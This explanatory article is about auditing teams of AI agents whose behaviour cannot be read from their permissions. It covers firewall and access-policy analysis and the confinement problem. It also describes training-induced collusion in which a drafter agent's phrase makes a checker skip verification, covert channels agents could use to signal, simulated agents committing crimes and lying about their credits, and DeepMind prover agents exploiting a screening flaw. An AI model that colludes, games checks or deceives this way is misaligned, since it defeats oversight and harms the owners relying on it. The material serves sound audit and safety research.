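# Auditing Teams of AI Agents Whose Behaviour Cannot Be Read from Their Configuration

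## Configurations, agent teams and audits

An audit of a team of AI agents is an attempt to establish from evidence how several AI systems behave when they work together. The practice grew out of computer security, where an auditor reads a system's settings and works out what they allow. The settings of an AI team still matter, but each agent's choices come from a neural network, a large set of numbers (weights) adjusted by training. When several agents have trained together, each agent's choices also depend on what the others write and do. An auditor can therefore read every setting correctly and still not know what the team will do.

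A system's *configuration* is its settings, meaning everything written down that fixes what its parts may do. Its *behaviour* is the actions and messages it produces when it runs, and how often it produces each. Frequency is included because two systems with the same range of possible actions can behave differently. For example, one system might pay one wrong invoice in a hundred thousand, while another pays one in ten.

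### Firewall rules and access policies

A firewall is a device or program that controls traffic between networks, or between single computers, that need different levels of protection. Scarfone and Hoffman (2009), in *Guidelines on Firewalls and Firewall Policy*, which they wrote for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), mention accounting and personnel as functions that organisations often wall off inside their own networks. The most basic kind of firewall is a packet filter. It compares each packet, the small unit in which data travels, with a list of rules. A rule can refer to the sender's address, the destination address, the protocol, the direction of travel, and the port, a number that usually identifies a service on the receiving machine. For example:

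> Allow inbound TCP traffic from 192.168.1.1 to 192.168.2.1, port 80.

This lets one computer reach a web server on another (TCP is the protocol, and 80 is the usual port for the web). Scarfone and Hoffman recommend blocking all traffic that no rule expressly permits, so a ruleset is normally a short list of the traffic to allow.

A packet filter does not inspect a packet's contents. It treats instructions to pay £500 and £500,000 identically if the addresses and ports match. More elaborate firewalls inspect contents, and can block an email with a program attached or a particular file-transfer command. Even then, someone set the criteria in advance, and an auditor can ask to see them.

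An *access policy* is a written rule about who may do what to which resource. (Security writers usually say "access control policy".) For example:

> The checker may read draft payments and mark them approved or rejected. The checker may not create or release payments.

NIST's *Access Control Policy and Implementation Guides* distinguishes the policy, which is a requirement, from the mechanism that enforces it, such as a list of permitted users attached to a file. An auditor has to check both, since a sound policy does little good if the software applies a different rule. This can be a lot to check, as FedRAMP, the US government programme that authorises cloud services, lists 131 controls and enhancements in the access-control family alone on its *Access Control (AC)* page.

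The same NIST guides call a state of access control "safe" if no permission can leak to an unauthorised party. This definition covers who can end up holding a permission, but not what the rightful holder does with it. Because the definition is so narrow, an auditor can prove safety in this sense for many practical configurations instead of sampling for it.

### Agents and agent teams

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, defines an agent built on a language model by its loop. The model plans how to make progress on a task, acts through its tools, observes the outcome, and repeats. Ordinary software around the model, called the harness, turns the model's output into actions and the results back into input. A program that takes one prompt and returns one answer is not an agent because it has no such loop.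 More generally, an *agent* is an AI system that chooses actions step by step towards a goal and observes their results, so chess engines and self-driving cars are also agents.

The *agent policy* is the learned rule by which an agent picks its next action. Researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn from a score, write it as π(a | h), the probability of action a given h, the history of what the agent has observed so far. It has little in common with an access policy, which is written by a person, can be read by another, and gives a yes or a no. The agent policy is learned rather than written, is stored in the weights, and gives a probability for each possible action. If the access policy permits a hundred actions in some situation, the agent policy determines which of them the agent takes, and how often.

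(Agents built on language models also run on written instructions, in a prompt. An auditor can read those and should. How the model responds to them is again a matter of the weights.)

An *agent team*, called a "multi-agent system" in the technical literature, is two or more agents whose actions or messages affect one another. Reid and colleagues count any channel of influence as a link between agents, including structured calls between programs, messages in plain English, and file systems that both agents read and write. They also count running copies separately, so three copies of one model, each with its own task and history, make a team of three.

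The shared file is the easiest of these links to overlook, because it looks like storage. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources, which commissioned the study, describes a real case in its own summary, *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026). In a public experiment, several agents shared a file system. One of them hallucinated a contact list and asked another to use it. The second agent created an empty file whose name implied that it should hold 93 contacts. The remaining agents took the file as evidence that the list had existed and had recently become corrupted. The whole group switched to recovering it, even though humans repeatedly told them that there had never been a list. The agents needed only permission to read and write files, which they had from the start.

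The organisations that Reid and colleagues consulted in mid-2026 rarely built agent teams on purpose. Many had several agents, which could come into contact through shared documents, calendars or code. The main exception was programming, where an agent called an *orchestrator* splits up a task, hands the parts to worker agents and combines their results. Customer-facing systems mostly passed a query from one agent to the next, often with only one active at a time. The sample was small and the field is changing quickly. Reid and colleagues expect agents to become more connected as they spread across business functions.

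To *optimise* a team is to use an automatic procedure to adjust it until it scores well on some measure. In training, the developer runs the team many times, scores each run, and changes the weights to make the kinds of action found in high-scoring runs more likely. For a team of three, the procedure searches for agent policies π₁, π₂ and π₃ that maximise the expected value of R, the score of a complete run. (An automated search over prompts or team layouts can also raise the expected score without changing the weights.) If R is a score for the whole team, one agent's action can raise it purely because another agent responds helpfully, which is how teamwork arises without anyone designing it. But R reflects only what somebody chose to include in it, so the procedure treats two ways of working that produce the same R as equally good, even if the system's owner would be appalled by one of them.

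### What auditors do

Security auditing has a settled vocabulary, and much of it comes from SP 800-53A, a standard most recently revised by NIST (2022). The standard covers how to assess controls, the safeguards that protect a system. NIST describes an assessment as determining how far the controls are correctly in place, operate as intended and produce the desired outcome. An organisation can assess its own controls or bring in an outside assessor.

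NIST's *assessment method* entry, in the institute's glossary, names three types of action by which an assessor obtains evidence: examine, interview and test.

To *examine* is to inspect, review, observe or analyse something, typically by reading a ruleset or a table of permissions. To *interview* is to talk with people in the organisation, such as the engineer who set up the firewall. To *test*, according to NIST's *Test* entry, is to exercise something under specified conditions and "compare actual with expected behavior". An assessor might test a firewall by sending a packet that the rules forbid and seeing whether it arrives.

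Configuration review is mostly examination, with some testing to confirm that the system follows the rules. Auditing an agent team is mostly testing, though studying old logs or looking inside a neural network is also examination. NIST uses "interview" for questioning people, so questioning an agent does not count as one. The agent's answer comes from the same weights as its other outputs, so it is closer to a test result and needs the same scepticism.

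Testing an agent team is also harder than testing a firewall. A test needs an expected behaviour to compare with, and a firewall rule already specifies one, such as that a certain packet should not get through. With an agent team, the auditor usually has to write the expectation ("the checker never approves a draft whose amount differs from the invoice") and then devise conditions in which a breach would show.

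In August 2025, NIST published a concept paper proposing sets of its controls tailored to AI systems. The proposed uses include both single agents and multi-agent systems, according to NIST's bulletin *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel*.

### An invented example: the invoice team

A hypothetical company pays its suppliers through three AI agents. The parts of this setup are ordinary. Each agent has only the permissions its job needs, and all three share a file of notes about suppliers ("moved offices in March", "send queries to the Leeds branch").

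| Agent | Job | Permissions on payments | Supplier notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafter | Turns an invoice into a draft payment | Create drafts | Read and write |
| Checker | Compares the draft with the invoice and the order | Read drafts, approve or reject them | Read and write |
| Releaser | Sends approved payments to the bank | Release approved drafts | Read and write |

The design is separation of duty, the principle that no single user should have enough privileges to misuse the system alone. Accountants would recognise it, and NIST's *SoD* entry gives nearly the same example: the person who authorises a paycheck should not also be able to prepare it.

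The company trains the team to settle invoices on time, scoring each run by the share of invoices paid by their due date. Early in training, the drafter happens to write "terms as before" mainly beside long-standing suppliers, whose invoices are nearly always right. When the checker approves those drafts without comparing them with anything, the queue moves faster and more invoices are paid on time. Training therefore reinforces both skipping the check and writing the phrase that triggers the skip. After enough runs, the drafter writes "terms as before" beside almost any supplier when the queue is long, and the checker approves any draft with the phrase.

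Training has created a convention between two agent policies without changing any setting. The table above and every firewall rule are as accurate as before, and the agents always had permission to do what they now do: the�drafter to write notes and the checker to approve drafts. The convention runs through a *side channel*, a route by which agents can pass information though nobody set it up for that purpose. The company provided the file for facts about suppliers, and it now also carries a signal to skip the check.

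The company should have penalised wrong payments in its score, but a penalty would not necessarily remove the convention. Suppose one draft in 500 is wrong, and the score penalises paying a wrong draft as much as 20 late invoices. Skipping the check then adds an average penalty per draft of 20/500, or 0.04, times the penalty for a late invoice. Skipping it still raises the score whenever it improves a draft's chance of being on time by more than four percentage points.

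Separation of duty assumes that the parties it separates are unlikely to collude. The NIST control, as given on the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 AC-5* page, reduces the risk of "malevolent activity without collusion". According to the Missouri Office of Administration's *CC Separation of Duties*, two authorised people are much less likely to collude than one person is to misbehave alone. This is reasonable for two employees, who would each have to find an accomplice and risk dismissal, but much less reasonable for two agents trained by the same procedure, over many runs, to raise the same score. Agents *collude* when some of them coordinate towards an outcome that conflicts with the goal the system was given, with or without malice. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources lists "collusive behaviour nobody instructed" among the failures that emerge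 when agents interact.

The example raises two questions, the first of which is how an auditor could find the convention. Examining the configuration will not reveal it, and interviews will not help if the engineers have never noticed it. The phrase is in the notes file, but among thousands of other remarks that look just as ordinary. Testing the checker by itself may falsely reassure the auditor, because with an empty notes file the checker compares every draft and catches every error. The convention appears only when the checker reads notes like those the drafter writes, and the auditor does not know beforehand which words matter, or that any do.

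An outsider might also be able to exploit this. Suppose invoices have a box for remarks, and the drafter copies those remarks into the notes. A supplier who types "terms as before" on an inflated invoice might get it approved unread, without having any permissions in the company's systems or knowing why the phrase works. Success depends on whether the checker's weights make it respond to the phrase wherever it appears, or only when it appears as the drafter would normally write it.

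## What can be proved from firewall rules and access policies

Reading the settings can settle some questions about the invoice team, such as whether the drafter's computer can reach the bank or whether the checker could ever release a payment, though it would not reveal the team's convention. Analysing the rules gives a proof because it covers every possible packet or request, including those nobody would think to try, whereas a tester can try only some of them.

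### Firewall rules as operations on sets

A packet's header comes before its contents and holds fields such as the addresses and the protocol. *Header Space Analysis* (Kazemian, Varghese and McKeown, 2012) ignores what these fields mean and treats the header as a string of L bits, which gives 2^L possible headers. It describes sets of headers with patterns of 0, 1 and x, where x means either 0 or 1. For four-bit headers, 1xxx is the set of eight headers that begin with 1.

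Every device in the network then becomes a function. It takes a packet's header and the socket where the packet comes in, and returns the header and socket with which the packet leaves, or nothing if the device drops it. Another function records which sockets the cables join. To find which packets can travel from one computer to another, the analyst starts with the set of all headers and applies the function of each device along the path in turn, feeding each result into the next. Leaving out the cables, device A followed by device B gives the composition of their functions, T_B(T_A(h)). If there are several paths, the analyst does this for each and takes the union of the results.

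Suppose that headers have four bits and that a packet must pass two firewalls. Firewall A passes headers that match 1xxx, and firewall B passes headers that match xx0x, where x can be either 0 or 1. The headers that get through are those that match both patterns, and the analyst can combine the patterns one bit at a time. Where one pattern has an x, the combined pattern takes whatever the other has in that position, so the result here is 1x0x. If one pattern has 0 where the other has 1, no header gets through.

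| | Bit 1 | Bit 2 | Bit 3 | Bit 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firewall A passes | 1 | x | x | x |
| Firewall B passes | x | x | 0 | x |
| Arrives | 1 | x | 0 | x |

Four of the 16 possible headers can arrive: 1000, 1001, 1100 and 1101, written together as 1x0x, where x is either bit. To prove that no header beginning with 0 can arrive, the analyst compares 1x0x with 0xxx. Their first bits differ, so no header matches both. This rules out eight headers without anyone sending a packet.

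Devices can also rewrite headers, as when a router at the edge of an office network replaces internal addresses with a public one. Suppose a device in front of firewall A sets the first bit to 1. The set that arrives is still 1x0x, but a sender can now use any header in xx0x, eight of the 16, because the device overwrites the first bit. An auditor who had read only the two firewalls' rules would wrongly believe that the sender needs a header starting with 1. Kazemian and colleagues avoid this mistake by running the functions backwards from the destination to find the headers that the sender could have used.

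Real headers are much longer. A source and a destination address of 32 bits each already allow about 18 billion billion combinations, too many to check one by one. The method instead processes whole sets of headers at once. Each device could in principle split a set into a great many pieces, but Kazemian and colleagues argue that in real networks a piece usually matches only a few rules. On that assumption, the running time grows with the square of the number of rules in a router rather than with 2^L, the number of possible headers.

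The software, Hassel, was tested on Stanford University's backbone network, which had more than 757,000 forwarding entries and 1,500 access rules. On a laptop, it took 13 seconds to work out what traffic could pass from the router for the student dormitories to the one for the computer science department. All the restrictions that an administrator had noted in comments in the configuration file turned out to hold.

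Hassel also found that packets could loop. Stanford had divided its network into virtual networks, each with its own mechanism for preventing loops. The mechanisms worked, but a packet could cross from one virtual network into another and back again, indefinitely if nothing else stopped it. Configuration analysis can therefore find faults that arise only when parts are combined, as long as the rules determine how they combine.

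### From configuration files to forwarding

Hassel used forwarding tables from routers that were already running, so its results held for the moment of the snapshot. Routers fill in these tables by exchanging announcements about which addresses they can reach, following instructions in their configuration files. *A General Approach to Network Configuration Analysis* (Fogel, Fung and colleagues, 2015) presented Batfish, a tool that works out from these files what the routers would do. An operator can therefore check a change before making it.

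Batfish translates the configuration files into logical facts (this link has a cost of 1) and rules (the best route is the one with the lowest total cost). The user specifies which links are up and which routes the neighbouring networks announce. Batfish then applies the rules until they produce no new facts. The resulting facts describe how each router will treat any packet. Next, a solver searches for a packet that breaks a requirement, such as one that arrives by one route but is dropped on another that the routers rank equally. If it finds one, Batfish traces the packet through the model and reports the routes and rules it matched, which the operator can use to find the faulty lines of configuration.

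Fogel and colleagues ran Batfish on two large university networks whose operators knew of no bugs. It found 191 violations of three consistency requirements. The operators agreed that 119 of these were undesirable and fixed 33, while some of the rest would have needed new cables or hardware. One fault was a misspelt name for the list that should have filtered one department's announcements. Because no list with that name existed, the router accepted every announcement from the department, which could have diverted to itself traffic meant for other departments or the wider internet.

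According to Fogel and colleagues, Batfish raises no false alarms and misses no violations, with three caveats. It can miss a fault that occurs only in an environment the user did not supply, and it can raise a false alarm if the user supplies an impossible environment. It does not support every configuration feature, though it warns the user when it finds an unsupported one. It also assumes that routers behave as configured.

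Khurshid, Zou and colleagues (2013) wrote in *VeriFlow* that configuration analysis in general "cannot find bugs in router software". Their tool is for networks in which a central controller sends forwarding rules to the switches. VeriFlow intercepts each rule before it reaches a switch and checks how it would affect the whole network. To save time, it groups packets that every device treats alike and rechecks only the groups that the new rule affects, so each check takes hundreds of microseconds.

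Checking the rules that a controller sends to its switches comes closer to checking the network's real behaviour, since a bug in the controller will show in those rules. But it would not detect a switch that disobeyed them. Similarly, checking an access policy would not detect a fault in the program that enforces it.

### Comparing access policies with a solver

Customers of Amazon Web Services (AWS) can write policies that control access to their files and machines. A policy can contain statements that allow or deny access, and AWS grants a request only if at least one statement allows it and none denies it. When a policy has a few dozen statements and some wildcards, it is hard to tell what it permits just by reading it.

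*Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT* (Backes, Bolignano and colleagues, 2018) describes Zelkova, Amazon's tool for analysing access policies. Zelkova turns each policy into a formula that is true of exactly the requests the policy allows. It then passes the formulas to a satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver, a program that either finds values that make a formula true or proves that there are none.

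Their example is a university course with an exam and an answer sheet in one folder. Policy X lets students read the exam and teaching assistants read both files. Policy Y lets everybody read everything in the folder, except that students may not read the answers. Writing p for the person, a for the action and r for the file, the formulas are:

> X: (a = read and p = student and r = exam) or (a = read and p = assistant and (r = exam or r = answers))
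>
> Y: (a = read and r is in the folder) and not (a = read and p = student and r = answers)

To compare them, Zelkova has the solver look for a request that X allows and Y forbids, that is, for values of p, a and r that make "X and not Y" true. There are none, so Y allows everything that X does. The solver does find requests that Y allows and X forbids, such as a student reading the class list, if that is in the folder too. Y also lets strangers read the answers, because it blocks only students from them, and whoever wrote it presumably forgot about everyone else.

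The company with the invoice team could use the same method. It would write a second policy as an upper limit ("the checker may read, approve and reject drafts, and nothing else") and have the solver search for a request that the real policy allows and the limit forbids. If a wildcard in the real policy gave the checker every action on payments, the solver would return an example, such as the checker releasing a payment. If the solver finds no example, the company has a proof that the policy stays within the limit.

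Wildcards make this problem PSPACE-complete, so all known algorithms for it can take exponential time in the worst case. The policies people actually write are much easier to check. Backes and colleagues report that Zelkova answers 99% of questions in under 160 milliseconds and that AWS runs it many millions of times a day.

Zelkova has been in production for more than seven years, according to *Modeling the AWS Authorization Engine* (Barnett, D'Antoni and colleagues, 2025). AWS customers can also use a service called IAM Access Analyzer to check a change of permissions before they deploy it. One of its checks is whether a policy makes a resource public. A solver needs an exact definition of "public". *Projective model counting for IP addresses in access control policies* (D'Antoni, Gacek and colleagues, 2024) explains that, as part of Zelkova's definition, a policy counts as public if it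 admits more than a certain number of internet addresses. The solver proves whether a policy meets that definition, which may not match what the customer had in mind.

The more serious difficulty is that several policies can apply to one request. In an example from Barnett and colleagues, a role called Ace in one customer's account sends a request to read from a photo store in another customer's account. The store's policy grants access to Ace's account but does not mention Ace. A policy in Ace's own account lets Ace read the photos. AWS allows the request because the store's owner has given access to Ace's account, and the policy in that account extends the access to Ace.

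An auditor who checked the two policies separately and required both to admit Ace would wrongly report that Ace cannot see the photos, because the store's policy on its own does not admit Ace. Barnett and colleagues therefore built a model of the whole decision, which treats the passing on of permissions as a separate step and uses Zelkova for the individual policies. They tested the model against the real authorisation software and AWS's documentation, and the odd cases they found led AWS to correct the documentation.

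### When permissions can change

The analysis so far has assumed that the rules stay fixed. In many systems, users can change the rules by creating files, sharing them and passing on rights. An orchestrator in an agent team can also change the rules as it works if it is allowed to start new worker agents and give them permissions.

Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976), in *Protection in Operating Systems*, asked whether one could predict the possible results of such changes. They describe a system by an access matrix, a table with a row for each subject (a user or a running program) and a column for each object (such as a file). Each cell lists the subject's rights over the object. Subjects can also be objects, so a program can have rights over another program or itself.

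Commands change the matrix. A command first checks that certain rights are present and then performs a series of basic operations, of which there are six: entering a right in a cell, deleting one, and creating or destroying a subject or an object. For example, a command for sharing a file might check that Sam owns it and then enter "read" in Joe's cell for that file. A right *leaks* if a command enters it in a cell that did not contain it, and a starting matrix is *safe* for a right if no sequence of commands can ever make that right leak. (Leaks are not always bad, since sharing a file is one. The analyst first removes the subjects who are trusted to share.)

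Harrison and colleagues proved that the question is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can correctly determine whether a system of this kind is safe for every such system and every starting matrix. Their proof uses Turing machines, which are idealised computers with a tape of cells, a head that reads and writes one cell at a time, and a finite number of internal states. Mathematicians already knew that no algorithm can tell, for every Turing machine, whether it will ever reach a given final state. Harrison and colleagues showed how to build an access matrix that imitates any given Turing machine.

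Each cell of the tape becomes a subject. To keep the cells in order, each subject owns the next one. A subject's rights over itself record the symbol in its cell and, if the head is there, the state of the machine. The right "end" marks the last cell used so far. If the tape reads W, X, Y and the machine is in state q with its head on the middle cell, the matrix is:

| | s₁ | s₂ | s₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
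| s₁ | W | own | |
| s₂ | | X, q | own |
| s₃ | | | Y, end |

Suppose the machine, in state q and reading X, writes Z, moves left and goes into state p. The corresponding command checks that one subject owns another and that the owned subject has the rights X and q over itself. It then replaces those two rights with Z and gives the owner the right p over itself. In the table, s₂ now has Z over itself, and s₁ has W and p over itself. When the head moves past the end of the tape, a command creates a new subject.

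At most one command can run at any point, and it does what the Turing machine would do next. The right that stands for the final state therefore leaks if and only if the machine reaches that state. No algorithm can always decide whether a Turing machine reaches its final state, so no algorithm can always decide safety.

The result is less discouraging than it sounds. It rules out a single method for all systems, but an analyst may still be able to prove a particular system safe, or a whole class of systems. (There are limits to this as well: Harrison and colleagues show that for some individual systems no algorithm can handle every starting matrix.)

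They identify two cases in which safety is decidable. In the first, every command performs a single basic operation. This limits the length of the shortest sequence of commands that leads to a leak, so an algorithm can try every sequence up to that length. Few real systems are so simple, since even creating a file and becoming its owner takes two operations. In the second, no command can create anything. The matrix has a fixed size and finitely many possible states, but deciding safety is still PSPACE-complete, like Zelkova's problem. For an agent team, this is a reason to fix the number of agents and the permissions they can hold, or at least to keep the power to create agents separate from the power to grant rights.

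About thirty years later, Tripunitara and Li, in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, found errors in the paper, one of which several textbooks had copied. In the proof for commands with a single operation, Harrison and colleagues had assumed that deleting a right can never help cause a leak. But suppose a subject already has a right, and the only commands are one that deletes it and one that enters it. The right can leak only if somebody deletes it first. Tripunitara and Li repaired the proof with a somewhat higher limit on the length of the sequence, so the case remains decidable.

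Harrison and colleagues also described a way to turn questions about one particular object, such as a certain file, into their general question. Tripunitara and Li found five flaws in this method, including that it can fail if someone destroys the object and creates it again. They proved in a different way that the question about a particular object is also undecidable. The original undecidability theorem still holds, though Tripunitara and Li closed a small gap in its proof, which did not cover machines that start in their final state.

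Tripunitara and Li also doubt that the 1976 definition of a leak is correct. Suppose that every Friday evening the invoice company takes away the checker's right to approve drafts, and restores it on Monday. By the 1976 definition, the right leaks every Monday. Tripunitara and Li would rather ask whether a subject can ever obtain a right that it did not have at the start, which they call simple safety. This is also undecidable in general, and it ignores a right that a command grants and then removes before it finishes. *On Protection in Operating Systems*, an earlier version of the 1976 paper by Harrison and colleagues, compares such a command to a "neat burglar". They deliberately counted the brief grant as a leak, since a program might copy a file before the right is removed.

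### The form of the answers

All these analyses establish whether some packet, request or series of commands could produce a given result under the rules. They don't establish how often that result occurs. For example, the pattern 1x0x covers a quarter of all possible four-bit headers, but with the same firewall rules it could match all of the packets actually sent or none of them.

The answers also depend on which channels the analyst included in the model. Kazemian and colleagues normally leave out packet contents, assuming they do not affect forwarding. Harrison and colleagues model who has which rights, but not what programs do with the data they read. If two agents can pass information by a route missing from the model, the proof does not cover that route. Computer scientists call the task of closing such routes the confinement problem.

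An analyst who includes the notes file in a model of the invoice team can prove that the checker cannot create or release payments, and that the releaser can send only approved drafts. The analysis will also show that the drafter can write text that the checker can read, and a cautious company might respond by removing the checker's access to the file. But the proof is the same before and after training creates the convention.

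## Why permissions do not determine what agents do

Training can change how the invoice team behaves without changing the proof, because the configuration determines only which actions are possible, not how likely each one is.

### Permitted sequences and their probabilities

Call what all the agents do in one step a joint action, and treat a run of the system as a sequence of joint actions. The configuration fixes a set S of permitted sequences. A sequence outside S has probability zero, whatever the weights. For a sequence s inside S, the agent policies supply the probability. If the agents choose separately at each step, P(s) is the product of π(a | h) over every agent and every step, where a is the agent's action and h is what it has observed so far. (If the outside world is unpredictable, for example in which invoices arrive, its probabilities multiply in as well.)

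Let B be the set of sequences that the system's owner would find unacceptable. The chance that a run goes wrong is the sum of P(s) over all sequences in both S and B. Configuration review establishes S but not P, so it proves the system safe only if no permitted sequence is in B. If even one is, the chance of a bad run could be anything from zero to one, as far as the configuration shows.

S is usually enormous. Three agents with four permitted actions each have 4³ = 64 possible joint actions per step, which makes 64¹⁰, or about 10¹⁸, possible sequences over ten steps. A computer checking a billion sequences per second would need more than 36 years. Header space analysis and solvers can deal with huge sets all at once, so size alone does not prevent a proof. A proof is difficult because permissions often cannot separate the good sequences from the bad ones.

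A wrong payment involves the same three actions as a correct one (draft, approve, release), in the same order, and differs only in the amount. Suppose again that one draft in 500 is wrong. If the checker compares every draft with its invoice and misses one error in 100, the team makes one wrong payment per 50,000 drafts. If the checker always skips the comparison, a team with the same configuration makes one per 500, a hundred times as many.

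### Permissions that combine

An auditor who reviews each agent separately can miss something the agents can do only together. Suppose the company lets the checker read suppliers' bank details, to compare them with the draft, and lets the drafter send emails, to ask suppliers about unclear invoices. Neither agent has the other's permission, but both can use the notes file, so the checker could copy the bank details into it and the drafter could email them to a stranger.

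Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, gives a method for finding such combinations. The analyst writes rules that say which abilities together produce a new one. A program starts with the agents' permissions, applies every rule whose conditions are all present, adds the results, and repeats until nothing new appears. The bank details need three rules:

| Abilities needed together | Result |
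|---|---|
| Checker reads bank details, checker writes notes | Bank details can reach the notes |
| Bank details can reach the notes, drafter reads notes | Drafter can obtain bank details |
| Drafter can obtain bank details, drafter sends email | Bank details can leave the company |

With only the checker's permissions, the program stops after applying the first rule. With only the drafter's permissions, it applies none. With both sets, it applies all three, and the bank details can leave.

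Spera also proves that two sets of permissions can each be safe when their union is not. The proof needs only two permissions and a forbidden result that requires both. Security specialists have known about such combinations for decades, as Spera acknowledges, but the example shows that no amount of care in checking agents one at a time can rule them out. In 900 recorded runs from two public benchmarks of tool use, 42.6% included a step that depended on several earlier abilities at once. This suggests that combinations are common in ordinary work, though not that they are often dangerous. (Spera has a commercial interest, since a provisional patent covers the method.)

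This part of the gap is the easiest to narrow, because checking the union of the agents' permissions is still configuration analysis. However, the program can find a combination only if somebody has written the rules for it. It also cannot treat a power the team is meant to have as forbidden. The drafter, checker and releaser will always be able to jointly pay any amount to any supplier, because paying suppliers is their job.

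### Messages through shared resources

The company could remove the checker's access to the notes file, which would close that route for bank details and for "terms as before". *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) explains why other routes are likely to remain.

Lampson's confinement problem is how to ensure that a program cannot pass a customer's private data to the program's owner. An obvious leak is to write the data to a file that the owner can read, but the program could also encode a few bits in the bill for its services. It could even use a file that it has permission only to read, because many systems stop one program from writing to a file while another is reading it. The confined program can open the file to signal a 1 and close it to signal a 0, and the owner's program can find out which by trying to write to the file. With two more files to mark when a bit is ready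 and when it has arrived, the program can send any number of bits.

Lampson sorts the routes into storage, legitimate channels (such as the bill) and covert channels, which nobody intended to carry information. One covert channel is the load a program puts on the computer, which other programs can detect because they slow down. Agents can use all three kinds as side channels.

Without the notes file, the invoice team would still have several channels for passing signals. The drafter might write the reference that appears on each payment, which is a legitimate channel. It might also choose the order in which drafts reach the checker. A signal to skip the check needs only one bit, and ten drafts can arrive in 3,628,800 orders, enough to encode 21 bits.

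Total isolation would solve the problem, but Lampson calls it impractical even for a single program, and agents that could not affect one another could not work as a team. He instead proposes masking, in which the customer decides everything the program puts into its legitimate and covert channels, and the operating system enforces this, if necessary by slowing the program down. The invoice company could do something similar by having ordinary software write the payment references and sort the drafts by invoice number.

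That would take little effort, but it deals only with two channels that somebody has thought of. Lampson doubted that there was a rigorous way to find every channel in even a moderately complex system. He also warned that enforcement could take a lot of resources, and suggested limiting how much information a channel can carry if the customer can tolerate a small leak. Such a limit makes sense for protecting a large database, but it helps much less against a convention that needs one bit per draft.

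### Behaviour alone and in company

Even if an auditor knew every channel, testing the agents one at a time would not show how they behave together. An agent responds to a history that includes what the others have written and done, so its behaviour can change while its weights stay the same.

Researchers at the Fraunhofer Institute for Open Communication Systems apply this idea to whole industries. One of their scenarios, described in Help Net Security's *When AI agents interact, risk can emerge without warning*, is an electricity grid in which agents act for households, regional groups and countries. Each agent can stay within its limits while the signals passing between agents affect prices and grid stability. This scenario is hypothetical, but two experiments from 2026 provide some evidence from running systems.

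### Emergence World

In *Emergence World*, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) built five simulated towns and put ten agents in each for 15 days. The agents needed credits to recharge their energy, and died if it ran out. Every town had the same starting conditions, the same catalogue of more than 120 tools, and the same written rules against theft, violence and arson. The towns differed in the language model behind the agents. Four towns used a single model each, from Anthropic, xAI, Google or OpenAI, and the fifth used all four.

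The tools for punching, stealing and arson remained available throughout. The set of permitted sequences was therefore the same in every town, and it included all the crimes. Emergence AI's *Emergence World*, the company's own account of the experiment, gives these totals:

| Model running the agents | Crimes | Agents alive at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 10 |
| GPT-5-mini | 2 | 0 |
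| Grok 4.1 Fast | 183 | 0 |
| Mixed | 352 | 3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 683 | 10 |

The Grok town lasted only about four days, so its daily rate of crime was about the same as the Gemini town's. The GPT-5-mini agents committed almost no crimes but neglected to keep themselves alive, and all died within a week. An auditor could have learned from each town's settings which model it used, but not whether it would have arsonists.

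The ranking also depends on what one counts. The Claude town had no crimes but the most confirmed deception. Akkil and colleagues checked suspicious messages against the record of credits and confirmed 18 cases there. In nearly all of them, an agent told others that it had no credits left when it still had some.

The exact numbers deserve little weight. Akkil and colleagues ran each town several times but report one representative run of each. They say the totals varied between runs while the general pattern held. Their breakdown of crimes by agent in the mixed town adds up to 237, not 352. They also used cheaper models instead of each developer's best, and newer models might behave differently. Emergence AI also has a commercial interest, because it sells agent systems to businesses. Verdict reports that Emergence's chief executive, Satya Nitta, used the results to argue for adding formal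 verification, meaning mathematical proof of what a system can do.

The mixed town bears on whether agents behave differently around other models. Agents running on Grok broke the rules in 4.6% of their actions when surrounded by other Grok agents, but in only 0.4% in the mixed town. For Gemini, the rate fell from 5.3% to 4.2%. Claude agents went from no violations to three in 8,168 actions.

Emergence AI presents the Claude result as evidence that a safe agent can pick up unsafe norms from its peers. But all three violations were by one agent, Kade, who threatened a Gemini agent once and stole from it twice after it had repeatedly burned down buildings, including Kade's home. A single quarrel is weak evidence for that claim. The Grok agents' behaviour changed much more, but that comparison is between three agents in a town that lasted 15 days and ten agents, in a wider range of roles, in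 a town that collapsed. The results are consistent with the idea that peers change an agent's behaviour, but they do not establish by how much.

### The DeepMind theorem provers

In the second experiment, agents on one team behaved differently despite having the same permissions and underlying model. *Can AI agents police each other?* (Kumari, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind researchers set 100 agents to work on 71 mathematical problems. All the agents ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro and were instructed not to cheat. They wrote their proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step.

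One agent found a weakness in the software that screened submissions and used it to pass off a trivial proof as a solution. The system automatically put every accepted solution in a shared library, where other agents could study it, and some agents also spread the method by direct message. The agents had correctly solved 37 problems before the discovery. Within about 27 minutes, they had used the exploit on the other 34.

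About 9% of the agents used the exploit readily, and another 5% did so after first keeping to the rules. About 24% objected. They warned others, filed bug reports and proposed repairs, and one stopped working until somebody fixed the system. The remaining 62% never noticed. Every agent had permission to submit a bad proof and to complain about one, but none could remove a bad proof or block its author, and nobody was monitoring the complaints as they came in.

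The incentives probably mattered, because the first accepted solution locked a problem for good, so an agent working honestly could lose it to one that cheated. What the agents had seen also mattered, since an agent that never came across the exploit could neither use nor report it. The researchers also gave each agent its own mathematical persona, so the agents were not perfect copies of one another. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* points out that the researchers had set out to study collaboration, not cheating. The percentages therefore describe this group and are a poor guide to how often other teams would cheat.

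### Instructions in prompts

Both experiments banned the misconduct in writing. A ban in a prompt only becomes part of the history h that the agent responds to, so it can make an action less probable but not impossible. Withholding a permission, by contrast, removes sequences from S. The ban can be mistaken for configuration because an auditor can open the file and read it.

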